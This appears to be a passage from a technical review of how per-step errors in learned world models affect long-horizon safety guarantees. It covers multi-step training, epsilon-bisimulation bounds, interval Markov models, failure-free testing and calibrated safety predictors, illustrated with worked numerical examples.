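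In a stochastic system, predictions must capture the dependence between steps as well as the correct probabilities at each step. Suppose the machine that degrades with probability 0.01 per step is normal now. A set of perfect predictors would give the correct probability that it is degraded at each of the next 20 steps, rising from 1% to 8.8%. If a simulator draws each step separately from these forecasts, the machine stays normal for all 20 steps in 29% of rollouts, compared with the true figure of 82%. As with the shuffled rollouts in the previous section, each step has the right probabilities but the dependence between steps is lost, and making each forecast more accurate cannot restore it.

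Training a model to predict several steps ahead can also teach it the wrong effect of actions. Suppose a gust pushes a drone off course by about a metre, the pilot steers back by the same distance with an error of about 10 centimetres, and a second gust follows. A model that predicts two steps ahead receives the starting position and the steering, but not the position after the first gust. In the recorded flights, strong steering to the left always follows a strong push to the right, so the drone ends up near its course however hard the pilot steers. The model would learn that a metre of steering moves the drone by one centimetre.

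A one-step model receives the position after the gust, so with enough data it can learn the true effect. Engineers can also avoid the problem by collecting data with actions chosen at random or in advance.

### Generating whole segments

Some models predict a block of future states together. Song and colleagues trained one that takes the current state and a block of planned actions, and returns all the resulting states in a single pass, without using one predicted state in the block as input for another. On 19 simulated humanoid tasks, policies trained with this model had the best average performance of the methods tested, and learned from the least data.

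That model is deterministic and is trained with squared error, so in a random system it would tend to predict the average future. In the model, the policy also commits to a whole block of actions, whereas the robot carries out only the first action and then plans again. This works well for training, but a failure rate estimated from the model would be for a robot that doesn't react until the end of each block.

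A stochastic segment model can represent how the steps in a block depend on each other, as long as it samples them jointly and training scores them jointly. Ctrl-World, for example, samples its five frames jointly. Longer runs still have to chain blocks together, so a 1,000-frame run feeds the model's output back about 200 times instead of 1,000. Anything that has to persist from one block to the next must be present in the frames the model receives as history.

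### Training for the right spread

The methods so far mostly try to keep rollouts close to recordings. Wan, Gan and Zhan (2026), in *Learning to Be Uncertain*, argue that a model should also learn how uncertainty changes with the horizon. Their model, HAUWM, learns from videos without recorded actions. In this setting even a predictable machine has many possible futures, because they depend on what its operator does next. An ensemble of predictors forecasts frames at randomly chosen horizons, and an extra loss term encourages the predicted variance to grow with the horizon.

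After further training for control, HAUWM clearly outperformed earlier methods on three sets of simulated robot tasks. These results show that the training is useful, but not that the predicted variances are correct. If a model of the tank doubled the correct variance at every horizon, its variance would also grow with the horizon.

In some systems, the variance should shrink over time. If someone drops a marble into a bowl, its position after one second is hard to predict, but after a minute it will almost certainly be at the bottom. A proper scoring rule applied at each horizon would reward the correct variance, whether or not it grows.

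In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), Alet and colleagues at Google DeepMind used such a rule to train a weather model called FGN. The rule was the continuous ranked probability score, which is the energy score for a single number. The loss scored the forecast for each location separately, with no term for how locations vary together. FGN still reproduced spatial patterns well and skilfully forecast the tracks of tropical cyclones, which depend on many places and times.

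The loss alone cannot explain this. Suppose the temperature in each of two towns has a standard deviation of one degree. A model could make the towns vary together, independently or in opposite directions and get the same score. But the standard deviation of the two-town average would be 1 degree if they varied together, 0.71 degrees if they varied independently and zero if they varied in opposite directions.

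FGN's design helps to choose between these possibilities. Each simulated forecast uses a short list of random numbers that affects the whole globe, so the model cannot give every location its own independent noise. This makes coherent patterns easier to produce but does not guarantee that they are realistic. The evidence that FGN learned realistic patterns comes from tests, and a model of a different system would need its own.

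### When multi-step training pays

Multi-step training sometimes improves predictions and sometimes wastes data. *Learning with Imperfect Models* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group as *Statistical Efficiency*, compared running a one-step model repeatedly with using a direct predictor for each horizon. Somalwar and colleagues' 2026 paper adds to this comparison a one-step model trained on its errors over several steps.

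They study linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the control input, plus normally distributed noise. The systems are stable, so disturbances die away. The control inputs are random, which avoids the problem with the drone pilot. All the predictors are linear, use only the latest observation and the planned inputs, and are fitted to minimise squared error. The main results describe what happens as the amount of training data, N, becomes very large.

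If the latest observation reveals the full state, all three methods converge to the best possible predictions. Their excess error, meaning the squared error beyond what noise makes unavoidable, shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The one-step model trained on single steps has the lowest excess error or ties for it, followed by the one-step model trained with a multi-step loss and then the direct predictors. The multi-step loss adds noise from several steps to each training example, and the direct predictors also have many more parameters to estimate.

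The difference is easy to calculate for a system with one variable, x′ = ax + e, where the noise has variance 1. At horizon h, the formulas of Somalwar and colleagues reduce to an excess error of

h²a^{2h−2}/N

for the one-step model trained on single steps, and

(1 + 3a² + 5a⁴ + … + (2h − 1)a^{2h−2})/N

for the direct predictor. With 10,000 training steps and a horizon of 10, they give the following results:

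| Coefficient a | Excess error, one-step model | Excess error, direct predictor | Unavoidable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00000004 | 0.0002 | 1.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.0083 | 0.0088 | 9.2 |

When a is 0.5, the direct predictor's excess error is thousands of times larger than the one-step model's. The present state has almost no influence on the state ten steps later, and the one-step model captures this by raising its coefficient to the tenth power. The direct predictor has to estimate the tiny remaining influence from noisy data. When a is 0.99, the two methods are almost equally efficient. In both cases, the excess is small compared with the unavoidable error, so choosing the less efficient method would add little to the total error. The choice could matter more with less data or many more variables.

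The order reverses if the observation leaves out part of the state, and the three methods then have different errors even with unlimited data. The direct predictors have the lowest error or tie for it, followed by the one-step model trained with a multi-step loss, and then the one-step model trained on single steps. Direct predictors can have the best weight for each horizon, while a one-step model has to use powers of a single weight. Training on single steps fits that weight without regard to later steps.

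One of the examples in the paper has a hidden variable q that pushes an observed variable p:

p′ = 0.9p + q + noise, q′ = 0.9q + noise.

Each noise term has variance 1, and so does the noise in the sensor that measures p. A one-step model that uses only the latest reading learns to give it a weight of 0.989, because the hidden push usually continues for at least one more step. After 20 steps, the push has largely faded, so the best weight is 0.37. Applying the one-step model 20 times instead gives a weight of 0.989^20, or about 0.80.

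| Method | Mean squared error 20 steps ahead |
|---|---|
| Direct predictor | 233 |
| Always predicting the average | 270 |
| One-step model trained on single steps | 283 |

The one-step model is therefore worse than a constant guess at this horizon, even though no other weight would predict the next reading better. Training with a multi-step loss would lower the weight and make the first few predictions less accurate.

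Somalwar and colleagues also tested one nonlinear system and found the same two rankings. Direct predictors again did better when used to control a system with hidden state. In one simulated case with a planning horizon of 20 steps, only the controller based on direct predictors kept the system stable. When the full state was observed, the one-step model gave better control if it was trained on single steps than if it was trained with a multi-step loss.

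Engineers can often give the one-step model more memory, an option these comparisons leave out. In the example above, a model that used past readings to keep a running estimate of q would satisfy the conditions under which one-step training works best. Unlike a set of direct predictors, it would also define a single distribution over whole trajectories. A multi-step loss is more useful when nobody knows what the observations leave out, or when a model that could represent it would be too large to train.

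## How per-step error changes the probability of a safety violation

Even a well-trained model has some error at each step, and a safety claim may cover thousands of steps. The tolerable error per step depends mainly on the claim's time limit and on how rare the forbidden event is.

### Properties of whole trajectories

Engineers call a statement a property if it is either true or false of each trajectory, such as "the robot never enters the forbidden zone within 1,000 steps". The probability that a property holds is the total probability of the trajectories for which it is true. Engineers often write properties in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". Here ◇ means "at some point", □ means "at every point", U means "until", and a superscript sets a time limit.

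| Property | In temporal logic |
|---|---|
| Never enter a forbidden state within T steps | □^{≤T} not forbidden |
| Reach the goal within T steps | ◇^{≤T} goal |
| Reach the goal within T steps, with no collision on the way | (not collision) U^{≤T} goal |

The probability that a system stays safe is one minus the probability that it ever reaches a forbidden state, so theorems about reaching a state also apply to safety.

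Words such as "forbidden" and "goal" are labels on states. The label "degraded" doesn't show how long an outage has lasted, so to check the property "no outage longer than k steps", engineers add a counter to the state. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) does this in a system that monitors household robots and self-driving cars and warns of likely violations. One of its rules requires a car to start moving within 100 control cycles (ten seconds) once the light is green and the way is clear. A countdown starts when those conditions hold and stops when the car moves. If the countdown runs out, the state changes permanently to "violation". The rule then becomes "never enter the violation state".

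With such a counter, we can compare the machine from earlier sections with the model that gives "degraded" a probability of 10% at every step. Starting from normal, the chance of an outage longer than 19 steps within 1,000 steps is 79% for the machine and about 10⁻¹⁷ for the model. However, this model has large one-step errors, with a total variation distance of 0.09 when the machine is normal and 0.81 when it is degraded. For smaller errors, we need a precise way to compare a model with a system.

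### ε-bisimulation

If we fix the policy and include in the state everything that affects the future, the real system and the model are both Markov chains, meaning that the next-state probabilities depend only on the current state. The two chains may have different states, for example if the model divides a continuous temperature into bins. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways to define closeness between such chains. The best known is ε-bisimulation.

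We start by placing the states of both chains in one collection and pairing states that should behave alike. A state can have several partners, every state is its own partner, and pairs work in both directions. The pairing R is an ε-bisimulation if, for every pair (s, t) and every set of states A, s and t have the same label and

P(s, A) ≤ P(t, R(A)) + ε.

Here P(s, A) is the probability of moving from s into A in one step, and R(A) is the set of partners of the states in A. The condition means that t can match any move from s, with a shortfall in probability of at most ε. The matching states are also partners, so the same condition applies at the next step. The model and the real system are ε-bisimilar if some ε-bisimulation pairs their starting states.

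If the two chains have the same states and the one-step total variation distance is at most ε at every state, pairing each state with its copy in the other chain satisfies the definition.

ε-bisimilarity does not carry over along a chain of pairs. Suppose there are 101 states whose chances of a crash at the next step are 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%. Each is 0.01-bisimilar to its neighbours, but the two at the ends behave in opposite ways.

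Some papers use a looser definition that compares probabilities only for sets containing all their members' partners. Such a set must include all 101 states or none of them, so the differences between these states don't affect the comparison. In *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, Bian and Abate (2017) use this to build two states that count as close for any ε above zero, even though one is certain to reach a particular kind of state within two steps and the other is certain not to.

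### Properties with a time limit

For ε-bisimilar states, Bian and Abate prove that the probability of any property with a limit of k steps differs by at most

1 − (1 − ε)^k.

The overlap argument gave the same limit for chains with the same states. The limit holds for every property of this kind at once, because each one corresponds to a set of label sequences. No smaller limit holds in general, because the two-state example from that argument reaches this one.

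Suppose an engineer wants to claim a failure risk of at most 1% over 1,000 steps, and the risk calculated with the model is 0.5%. That leaves 0.5 percentage points for model error. Setting 1 − (1 − ε)^1,000 equal to 0.005, where ε is the per-step error, gives an ε of about 5 in a million. For 10,000 steps, ε would have to be about 0.5 in a million.

There is rarely enough data to confirm that a model is this accurate. If a transition has a true probability of one half, estimating it with a standard error of 5 in a million takes 10 billion observations from that one state.

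Some requirements include a probability threshold, such as "the chance of recovery within 10 steps is at least 95%". If the true chance is 95.1% and the model's is 94.9%, the system meets the requirement but the model does not. In *Sound Approximate and Asymptotic Probabilistic Bisimulations for PCTL*, Bartoletti, Murgia and Zunino (2023) prove that a requirement that holds in one chain also holds in a nearby one if its thresholds are relaxed in proportion to the number of steps.

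### Properties without a time limit

Bartoletti and colleagues compare an ideal padlock, which nobody can open without the combination, with a real one that someone could open by guessing. Suppose the real padlock has 100,000 combinations and a thief tries one at random at each step. The thief's chance of opening the padlock at any given step differs by only 1 in 100,000 between the two. But the thief has a 1% chance of opening the real one within 1,000 steps and a 99.995% chance within a million, and with unlimited steps is certain to open it.

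Without a time limit, then, even the smallest one-step error can completely change the answer. Spork and colleagues illustrate this with three states that are ε-bisimilar to each other for any ε above zero, although their probabilities of ever reaching a goal are 0, ½ and 1. We can build such states as follows:

- One state never changes.
- Another moves to the goal with probability ε/2 and to a dead end with probability ε/2, and otherwise stays where it is.
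- The third moves to the goal with probability ε and otherwise stays where it is.

If ε is one in a billion, no practical test could distinguish these states, and over 1,000 steps their probabilities of reaching the goal differ by at most one in a million.

Measures of difference that cover unlimited time can change abruptly for the same reason. Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2025) warn in *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* that one common measure, the probabilistic bisimilarity distance, may jump after a minuscule change in the transition probabilities, which makes it unreliable for models estimated from data. Fatmi and Kiefer (2026) show in *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* exactly when such jumps occur, and find that checking for them takes little computation beyond that needed for the distance itself.

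Ordinary methods of fitting a model can introduce such tiny probabilities. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues estimate transition probabilities from counts. By default, they add one to the count of every transition that the rules of the domain allow, so that a transition missing from the data does not get a probability of zero. Suppose a state has four allowed successors, one of them unsafe, and the data contain 1,000 departures from it, none of them to the unsafe state. The model then gives the unsafe transition a probability of 1 in 1,004. Over 1,000 visits to the state, the modelled chance of at least one unsafe transition is 63%, even if that transition never happens in the real system. Without the added counts, the modelled chance would be zero, which is too low if the transition is possible.

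### When the outcome is settled early

In the three-state example, a state that can never reach the goal has the same label as states that can. Engineers can prevent this by giving all states that cannot reach the goal a separate label, here "dead end". Let N be the number of steps until the system reaches either the goal or a dead end. For two ε-bisimilar states, the probabilities of ever reaching the goal then differ by at most

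ε × E(N),

where E(N) is the expected value of N. The reason is that an error can affect the outcome only while the outcome is still open. The i-th step therefore adds at most ε times the probability that the outcome is still open before that step. These probabilities add up to E(N).

Spork and colleagues show that this limit is also tight. Suppose that at each step a robot carrying a cup has a 1% chance of delivering it and a 1% chance of dropping it. It delivers half of its cups, and an attempt takes 50 steps on average. A model that puts these chances at 0.9% and 1.1% has a one-step error of 0.001 and predicts a delivery rate of 45%. The difference of 5 percentage points is exactly 0.001 × 50.

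The theorem treats the two chains symmetrically, so E(N) can come from either one, and an engineer can estimate it from rollouts. For a safety property, the "goal" in the theorem is the forbidden state, and a dead end is a state from which failure is impossible, such as a robot that has finished its task and switched off. The bound is useful for tasks that end soon. A machine that runs until it fails has no dead end, so E(N) is its expected lifetime. The model must also have the same dead ends as reality. If it gives a switched-off robot a one-in-a-billion chance of entering a forbidden state at each step, the switched-off state is not a dead end in the model, and the theorem does not apply.

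### Telling two chains apart over unlimited time

Total variation distance also stops being useful when there is no time limit. Suppose two finite Markov chains have the same states but differ in at least one transition probability, and each is irreducible (it can get from any state to any other). An observer who watched the states forever could tell which chain produced them with certainty.

Suppose one machine degrades with probability 0.01 per step and another with probability 0.0101. Over unlimited time, the share of normal steps followed by a degraded one settles at 1% for the first machine and 1.01% for the second. The event "this share settles at 1%" therefore has probability 1 for the first machine and 0 for the second, so the total variation distance between them is 1, the maximum. Any imperfect model of such a system is also at this distance from it over unlimited time.

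*Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains* (2015) studies the harder case in which an observer sees only symbols that the states produce. It proves that an observer who knows both chains can tell them apart with as little error as desired if and only if their distance is 1. In one of its examples, counting how often each symbol appears is enough. *Linear Distances between Markov Chains* (2016) shows that if both chains are unknown, no amount of observation can establish with high probability whether their distance is 1.

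### Relative error in rare events

Suppose a system's true probability of failure is 2 in a million at each step, which gives it an 18% risk of failure over 100,000 steps. The table compares several models with this system.

| Model's failure rate per step | One-step distance from the truth | Model's risk over 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in a million | 0.000001 | 26% |
| 2 in a million | 0 | 18% |
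| 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 9.5% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.000002 | 0.01% |

The model in the last row understates the risk by a factor of about 1,800, even though its one-step distance, like all the others, is negligible by ordinary standards. For rare failures, the ratio between the modelled and real rates matters more than the difference.

Suppose that in every state the real chance of immediate failure is between 0.9 and 1.1 times the model's, and the model is otherwise exact. Then the real risk of failure over any horizon is also between 0.9 and 1.1 times the model's, so the relative error doesn't grow with the number of steps.

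Small relative errors at each step can compound into a large error in the predicted probability of a safety violation. Suppose a violation requires 20 unlikely steps in a row, and the model understates the probability of each one by 10%. It then gives the whole sequence only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of its true probability, which understates the risk by a factor of about eight.

*Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem in systems where events can happen at any moment. A single absolute tolerance for transition rates can treat two changes alike even when their effects differ greatly. In the paper's example, raising one rate from 10 to 11 barely affects the chance of reaching a goal by a deadline, while another change of at most one unit cuts the probability that the next move is to the goal from 1/2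 to 1/21.

Their solution allows a relative error in the rate at which the system leaves each state, and an absolute error in the probabilities of where it goes next. This suits a component that can only fail, because its failure rate is the rate at which it leaves its working state. If failure is one of several possible next states, the absolute error still applies to its probability, and the problem in the table remains.

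### When the worst case is too pessimistic

The limit 1 − (1 − ε)^k covers the worst possible pair of chains, and many pairs are much closer than it allows. Suppose two traffic models give a driver an equal chance of turning left or right at a junction two steps away. The direction is settled at the start in one model and at the junction in the other. If the labels record only the car's position, the trajectories have the same distribution in both models, so every property has the same probability. But ε cannot be lower than ½, because after one step the driver is committed to a direction in only one of the models. With ε = ½, the limit for two steps is 75%, although the true difference is zero. Bian and Abate use a pair of states with this structure to show that the limit can be loose.

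Another test uses a weather model in which humidity is continuous. Dividing humidity into 1,000 bins gives a probability of 0.3654 for two consecutive rainy days within the next three, with a calculated error bound of 0.003. The exact answer is 0.3658, so the actual error is about one-seventh of the bound.

The limit can be much looser over long horizons, because many errors have little to do with safety. Let V_j(s′) be the probability, in the model, of a violation within j steps of state s′. The real risk over T steps minus the model's risk is exactly

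the sum over steps t = 1, …, T of E_P[ Σ_{s′} (p(s′ | s) − q(s′ | s)) × V_{T−t}(s′) ],

where s is the state before step t and E_P averages over real trajectories. An error therefore affects the risk only if it shifts probability between next states that are not equally dangerous.

Suppose a driving model has a one-step error of 0.001, but only in how it divides probability among safe states, such as which of two quiet lanes a distant car takes. If the probability of a later violation differs by at most one percentage point among those states, each step adds at most 0.001 × 0.01 to the error in the predicted violation probability. Over 1,000 steps, the total error is at most one percentage point, compared with a general limit of 63 percentage points.

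*Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (2016) suggests requiring more accuracy in states that the system visits often and less in others. This makes good use of limited data, but it can misjudge the risk if the rare states are the dangerous ones. Suppose a car skids once every 10,000 steps on average and crashes in half of its skids. Its probability of crashing within 1,000 steps is 4.9%. A model that puts the chance of a crash during a skid at 5% instead of 50% gives a probability of 0.5%, although it is wrong in only one step out of 10,000.

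Worst-case bounds on the training data needed can be just as pessimistic. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues use a formula in which the number of visits required to each state grows with the square of an amplification factor. This factor measures how strongly one-step errors affect the final probability. In driving, where the system usually stays in the same state from one control cycle to the next, the factor is between 10⁷ and 10⁸. With a factor of 10⁷, estimating a probability to within five percentage points would take around 10¹⁷ visits to a state with two equally likely successors.

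They settled for a weaker guarantee that covers one property at a time, and trained each driving model on 30 recorded runs, which they acknowledge is far too few even for certification. The monitor still gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios, but the timing could depend heavily on the alarm threshold. In one collision scenario, an alarm triggered when the predicted chance of staying safe fell below 30% gave 0.34 seconds of warning, while a 70% threshold gave 23.87 seconds. The model could show that danger was increasing, but this is not evidence that its probabilities were accurate.

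### How many failure-free runs a claim requires

Engineers can also test a safety claim directly by running the real system and counting failures. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. After n runs without a failure, an engineer can therefore be 95% confident that the risk per run is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

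Supporting a claim that the risk over 1,000 steps is at most 1% takes about 300 failure-free trajectories, each 1,000 steps long. Supporting a claim of 0.1% takes about 3,000. The trajectories have to be independent, use the same policy the system will use, and start under the conditions in which it will operate. For example, 300 runs made on one dry afternoon provide little evidence about the risk in rain.

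A system can satisfy the claim and still be likely to fail this test. If its true risk is 0.5%, half the claimed maximum of 1%, the chance of at least one failure in 300 runs is 78%. A system needs a risk well below the limit to have a good chance of passing; at 0.1%, it passes 74% of the time. If one failure occurs, supporting the 1% claim takes about 470 runs in total, provided the engineer planned for this before starting.

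Estimating a probability of unknown size takes many more runs. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) uses a standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, by which

ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

trajectories are enough to estimate the probability of a property to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ. (Here ε is the error in the estimate, not the one-step error.) For an error of one percentage point and 95% confidence, this comes to about 18,400 trajectories. If the property has no time limit, stopping each trajectory at T steps adds a second error, which further trajectories of the same length cannot reduce.

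The 300 trajectories contain 300,000 transitions, and it would often be easier to collect that many in short runs. If none of them ends in failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 on their average failure rate. At that rate, the risk over 1,000 steps is 1%, but this holds only if the failure rate is the same at every step.

Suppose a robot's gripper starts to overheat after 900 steps, and from then on the robot has a 0.1% chance of dropping its load at each step. Its chance of dropping the load during a 1,000-step run is 9.5%. An engineer could record 300,000 transitions in 3,000 runs of 100 steps and never see a failure, because every run ends before the gripper overheats. With 300 full-length runs, which contain the same number of transitions, the chance of seeing no failures would be about 1 in 10 trillion.

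## Safety guarantees that allow for rollout error

Testing a safety claim on the real system can take hundreds or thousands of full-length runs, and some failures are too severe to risk even once. Proving the claim in a world model avoids both problems, but the proof has to allow for the model's errors.

### What a proof asks of the world model

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose safety proofs for AI systems in general, from self-driving cars to medical advisers. Their approach has three components: a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, and a verifier. Relative to the world model, the verifier either proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability of a violation.

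For this approach, the model should therefore cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overstate the range of possible effects. It should represent uncertainty about its own parts, including "Knightian" uncertainty, which can't be assigned a probability. Engineers should also be able to audit the model or monitor its assumptions during operation. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide, and place a trained black-box simulator one level above having no model.

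Suppose the verifier shows that the risk in the model is at most 1% over 1,000 steps. To conclude that the real risk is also no more than about 1%, we need evidence that the model is accurate over 1,000 steps, which one-step calibration doesn't provide. The faulty tank model, which pulls the temperature towards its set point by 5% per step instead of 1%, has a perfectly uniform PIT. A verifier could correctly prove that the modelled tank, starting at its set point, stays within 15 degrees of it for 1,000 steps with a probability of at least 99.3%. The real tank leaves that range in more than three-quarters of such runs, and a better verifier would not help because the error is in the model.

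### Subtracting an error budget

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a simple correction in a footnote. Suppose a policy provably satisfies its specification in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. The policy then satisfies the specification in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. This is the overlap argument applied to a proof, with ε as the one-step total variation distance. If the verifier finds a risk of r in the model instead of zero, the real risk is at most

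r + 1 − (1 − ε)^n.

As in the previous section, the gap between r and the permitted risk is the allowance for model error. An engineer can use up less of it by setting a different ε for each phase of a task. Suppose a drone's model has an ε of 1 in 10,000 during the 50 steps of landing and 1 in a million during the other 950. The two phases use up about 0.5 and 0.1 percentage points. Applying the landing figure to the whole flight would use up about 9.5.

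This method is simple enough for an auditor to follow, and one subtraction covers every property with the same time limit. But ε is hard to find. A calibration test doesn't measure it, and estimating it directly would take the large amount of data described in the previous section. In practice ε will probably have to be assumed, and the guarantee is very sensitive to its value. If a policy is certain to be safe in the model, its guarantee over 1,000 steps is 99.8% when ε is 2 in a million, but only 37% when ε is 1 in 1,000.

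Dalrymple and colleagues address the objection that the world may be too complex for any model to be accurate enough. They reply that uncertainty in the model can carry through to the guarantee, making it weaker instead of false. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Both replies seem right, though a guarantee weakened to 37% is of little use.

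Their other reply is that if an AI system could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, that would show that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing for long horizons, because an agent can correct its forecasts as new observations arrive, whereas a proof completed in advance needs the right probabilities for everything that might happen.

### Verifying against a set of transition probabilities

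An interval Markov model gives a range for each transition probability instead of a single number. The verifier works backwards from the end of the horizon to find the highest risk that any choice of probabilities within the ranges could produce.

Suppose it has already calculated the worst risk from each state of a machine with ten steps left. For a degraded machine with 11 steps left, it proceeds as follows:

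| Next state | Worst risk from there | Allowed probability | Worst choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 100% | 1% to 3% | 3% |
| Degraded | 40% | 80% to 93% | 92% |
| Normal | 10% | 5% to 15% | 5% |

The lower ends of the ranges add up to 86%. The verifier assigns the remaining 14 percentage points to the most dangerous state until that state reaches its upper limit, and then to the next most dangerous. The worst-case risk for the degraded machine is therefore 0.03 × 100% + 0.92 × 40% + 0.05 × 10%, or 40.3%. Unlike an error budget, this method raises the risk bound only for errors that could increase the risk.

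Theorists model the worst case as an adversary who picks the probabilities. The backward calculation lets the adversary choose new probabilities at each step, but an adversary who must keep the same ones throughout may be able to do much less harm.

Suppose a worn wheel pulls a robot to the left at each step with an unknown probability between 10% and 90%, and otherwise to the right. The robot crashes if it goes left and then right. If the adversary must use the same probability p for both steps, the risk of a crash is p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. The risk rises to 81% if the adversary can use 90% for the first step and 10% for the second.

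The right version depends on whether the unknown stays fixed or can change at each step, as did the choice between drawing a model once per rollout and drawing one at every step. The wheel is equally worn throughout, so a single choice is appropriate. (Ordinary interval models set the range for each state separately, so they would also need a rule that the probability is the same in every state.) A pedestrian, however, may behave differently at every step. Dalrymple and colleagues propose describing people by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check the specification against each one. This removes the need for an accurate model of human behaviour, but it can be too cautious to be useful. If every pedestrian might step into the road at any moment, almost no way of driving through a town would count as safe.

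Allowing a new choice at each step is the cautious option, since the adversary can always repeat the same choice. It is also the only valid option if the state leaves something out. In the warning-light example, the chance that the light comes on after a step with it off ranges from 0.9%, after a long time off, to 38%, if it was on just before that step, so no single number describes the real system. An adversary who chooses anew at each step covers every history, but the resulting bounds are loose, because the chance that the light stays off for the next 20 steps could be anywhere from almost zero to 83%.

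Any such proof depends on the ranges it assumes, and in their October 2026 review Wang and colleagues note that robust planning needs a justified set of models. If an engineer allows the tank's coefficient to lie between 0.95 and 0.99 and its noise variance between 1 and 1.0804, the worst fixed choice of values puts the tank beyond 15 degrees 4.2% of the time, a sensible upper limit on the true figure of 3.4%. But an engineer who trusted the one-step test might allow only coefficients from 0.94 to 0.96, which gives a worst case of 0.005%, far below the true figure.

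The ranges can come from confidence intervals calculated from data, but a large model needs many of them. With 10,000 transitions and 95% intervals, about 500 intervals would be expected to miss the true value. To be 95% sure that all 10,000 are right, each interval needs a confidence level of 99.9995%, which makes a typical interval 2.3 times as wide. Each range also has to hold for every real situation that the engineer has grouped into a state, and calibration only checks the average over the group.

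### Calibrating the safety outcome itself

Instead of proving that a world model is accurate, engineers can use it to predict whether the system will be safe and then measure how reliable those predictions are. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, tested this on three systems that a neural network controls using camera images:

- a simulated racing car, which is safe while it is on the track;
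- a simulated cart balancing a pole, which is safe while the pole is within 6 degrees of vertical;
- a small physical "donkey car" on a two-lane track, which is safe while it stays in the right lane.

Each predictor receives a series of recent images and estimates whether the system will be safe k steps later. Direct predictors go straight from the images to the answer. World-model predictors first forecast the future in a compressed form, and an evaluator then classifies the forecast as safe or unsafe. The table gives the best result from four direct and four world-model predictors, measured by F1 score, which penalizes both unsafe cases labelled safe and safe cases labelled unsafe. A perfect score is 100.

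| System | Steps ahead | Best direct predictor | Best world-model predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 60 | 88.0 | 94.6 |
| | 120 | 80.9 | 89.4 |
| | 180 | 75.1 | 79.0 |
| Cart pole | 10 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| | 20 | 94.5 | 99.1 |
| | 30 | 95.2 | 95.2 |
| Donkey car | 30 | 89.0 | 88.2 |
| | 60 | 83.7 | 83.7 |
| | 90 | 77.2 | 77.2 |

The evidence is mixed for Mao and colleagues' conclusion that world-model predictors are better over long horizons. At the longest horizon, the best world-model predictor won on the racing car and tied on the other two systems. Four of the nine comparisons are ties to two decimal places, which is surprising for different networks. The win on the racing car depended on one design, which compresses images into discrete codes. At 180 steps, the other three world-model predictors scored lower than every direct one.

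In an earlier study of the racing car and the cart pole, *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2023) found the opposite. World-model predictors deteriorated faster than direct predictors as the horizon grew, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of learning coherent long-term dynamics. World-model predictors do have a practical advantage in that, unlike direct predictors, they don't need to be retrained for each new horizon.

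One effect of rollout error is to make the evaluator less accurate. On real images of the racing car, an ordinary evaluator had an F1 score of 99.6. On forecast images that looked unlike the training data, its score fell to 63.9, and it labelled 53% of the unsafe cases as safe. Mao and colleagues reduced this to 7% by adjusting the evaluator during use so that it gave consistent answers for several distorted copies of the same image. At the longest horizon on each system, however, even the complete predictor with the fewest such errors labelled between 28% and 37% of unsafe cases as safe.

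Mao and colleagues therefore recommend predicting a probability of safety instead of a yes-or-no label. They adjusted each predictor's probabilities using held-out data, then measured the average gap between the predicted probability and the observed frequency. On the racing car at 180 steps, every gap was below 5 percentage points. On the donkey car at 90 steps, the gaps ranged from 3 to 24 points.

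A small gap doesn't guarantee a useful forecast. One world-model predictor for the racing car had a gap of 0.07 points at 180 steps, but its Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%.

### What the conformal guarantee covers

Mao and colleagues add error bars using conformal prediction, which measures a predictor's errors on held-out cases and uses a high percentile of them as the error bar for the next case. If the next case comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, its error falls within the bar with the chosen probability, even if the predictor is inaccurate.

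The method sorts the held-out predictions by predicted chance of safety and divides them into equally sized groups. It then draws many random samples from each group. The error for each sample is the gap between the average prediction and the share of cases that were actually safe. With 1,000 samples and a target of 95%, the error bar is the 951st smallest gap.

On test data, the bars covered 96.2% of the gaps for the racing car, 96.1% for the cart pole and 98.5% for the donkey car. The bars averaged ±9.2, ±4.1 and ±6.3 percentage points, respectively. A predicted 90% chance that the racing car is safe therefore means a chance of roughly 81% to 99%. That range could help in deciding when the car should slow down, but it couldn't support a claim that the car is safe 99.9% of the time.

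The guarantee applies to averages over groups, not to individual predictions. It also covers safety only at step k, so a car that leaves the track at step 40 and returns by step 60 counts as safe in a 60-step test. Engineers could label whole trajectories instead, but each label would then require a complete run.

A change of policy, horizon or conditions breaks the assumption that the next case comes from the same distribution. A policy that takes corners faster will leave the track from positions where the old one did not, and an error measured at 60 steps cannot be used to predict the error at 180. Mao and colleagues set the width of the error bar for each group of predictions in advance, so their suggestion that unfamiliar situations will lead to wider error bars does not always hold. If a predictor wrongly gives an icy corner a 95% chance of safety, that prediction gets the same error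 bar as every other prediction near 95%.

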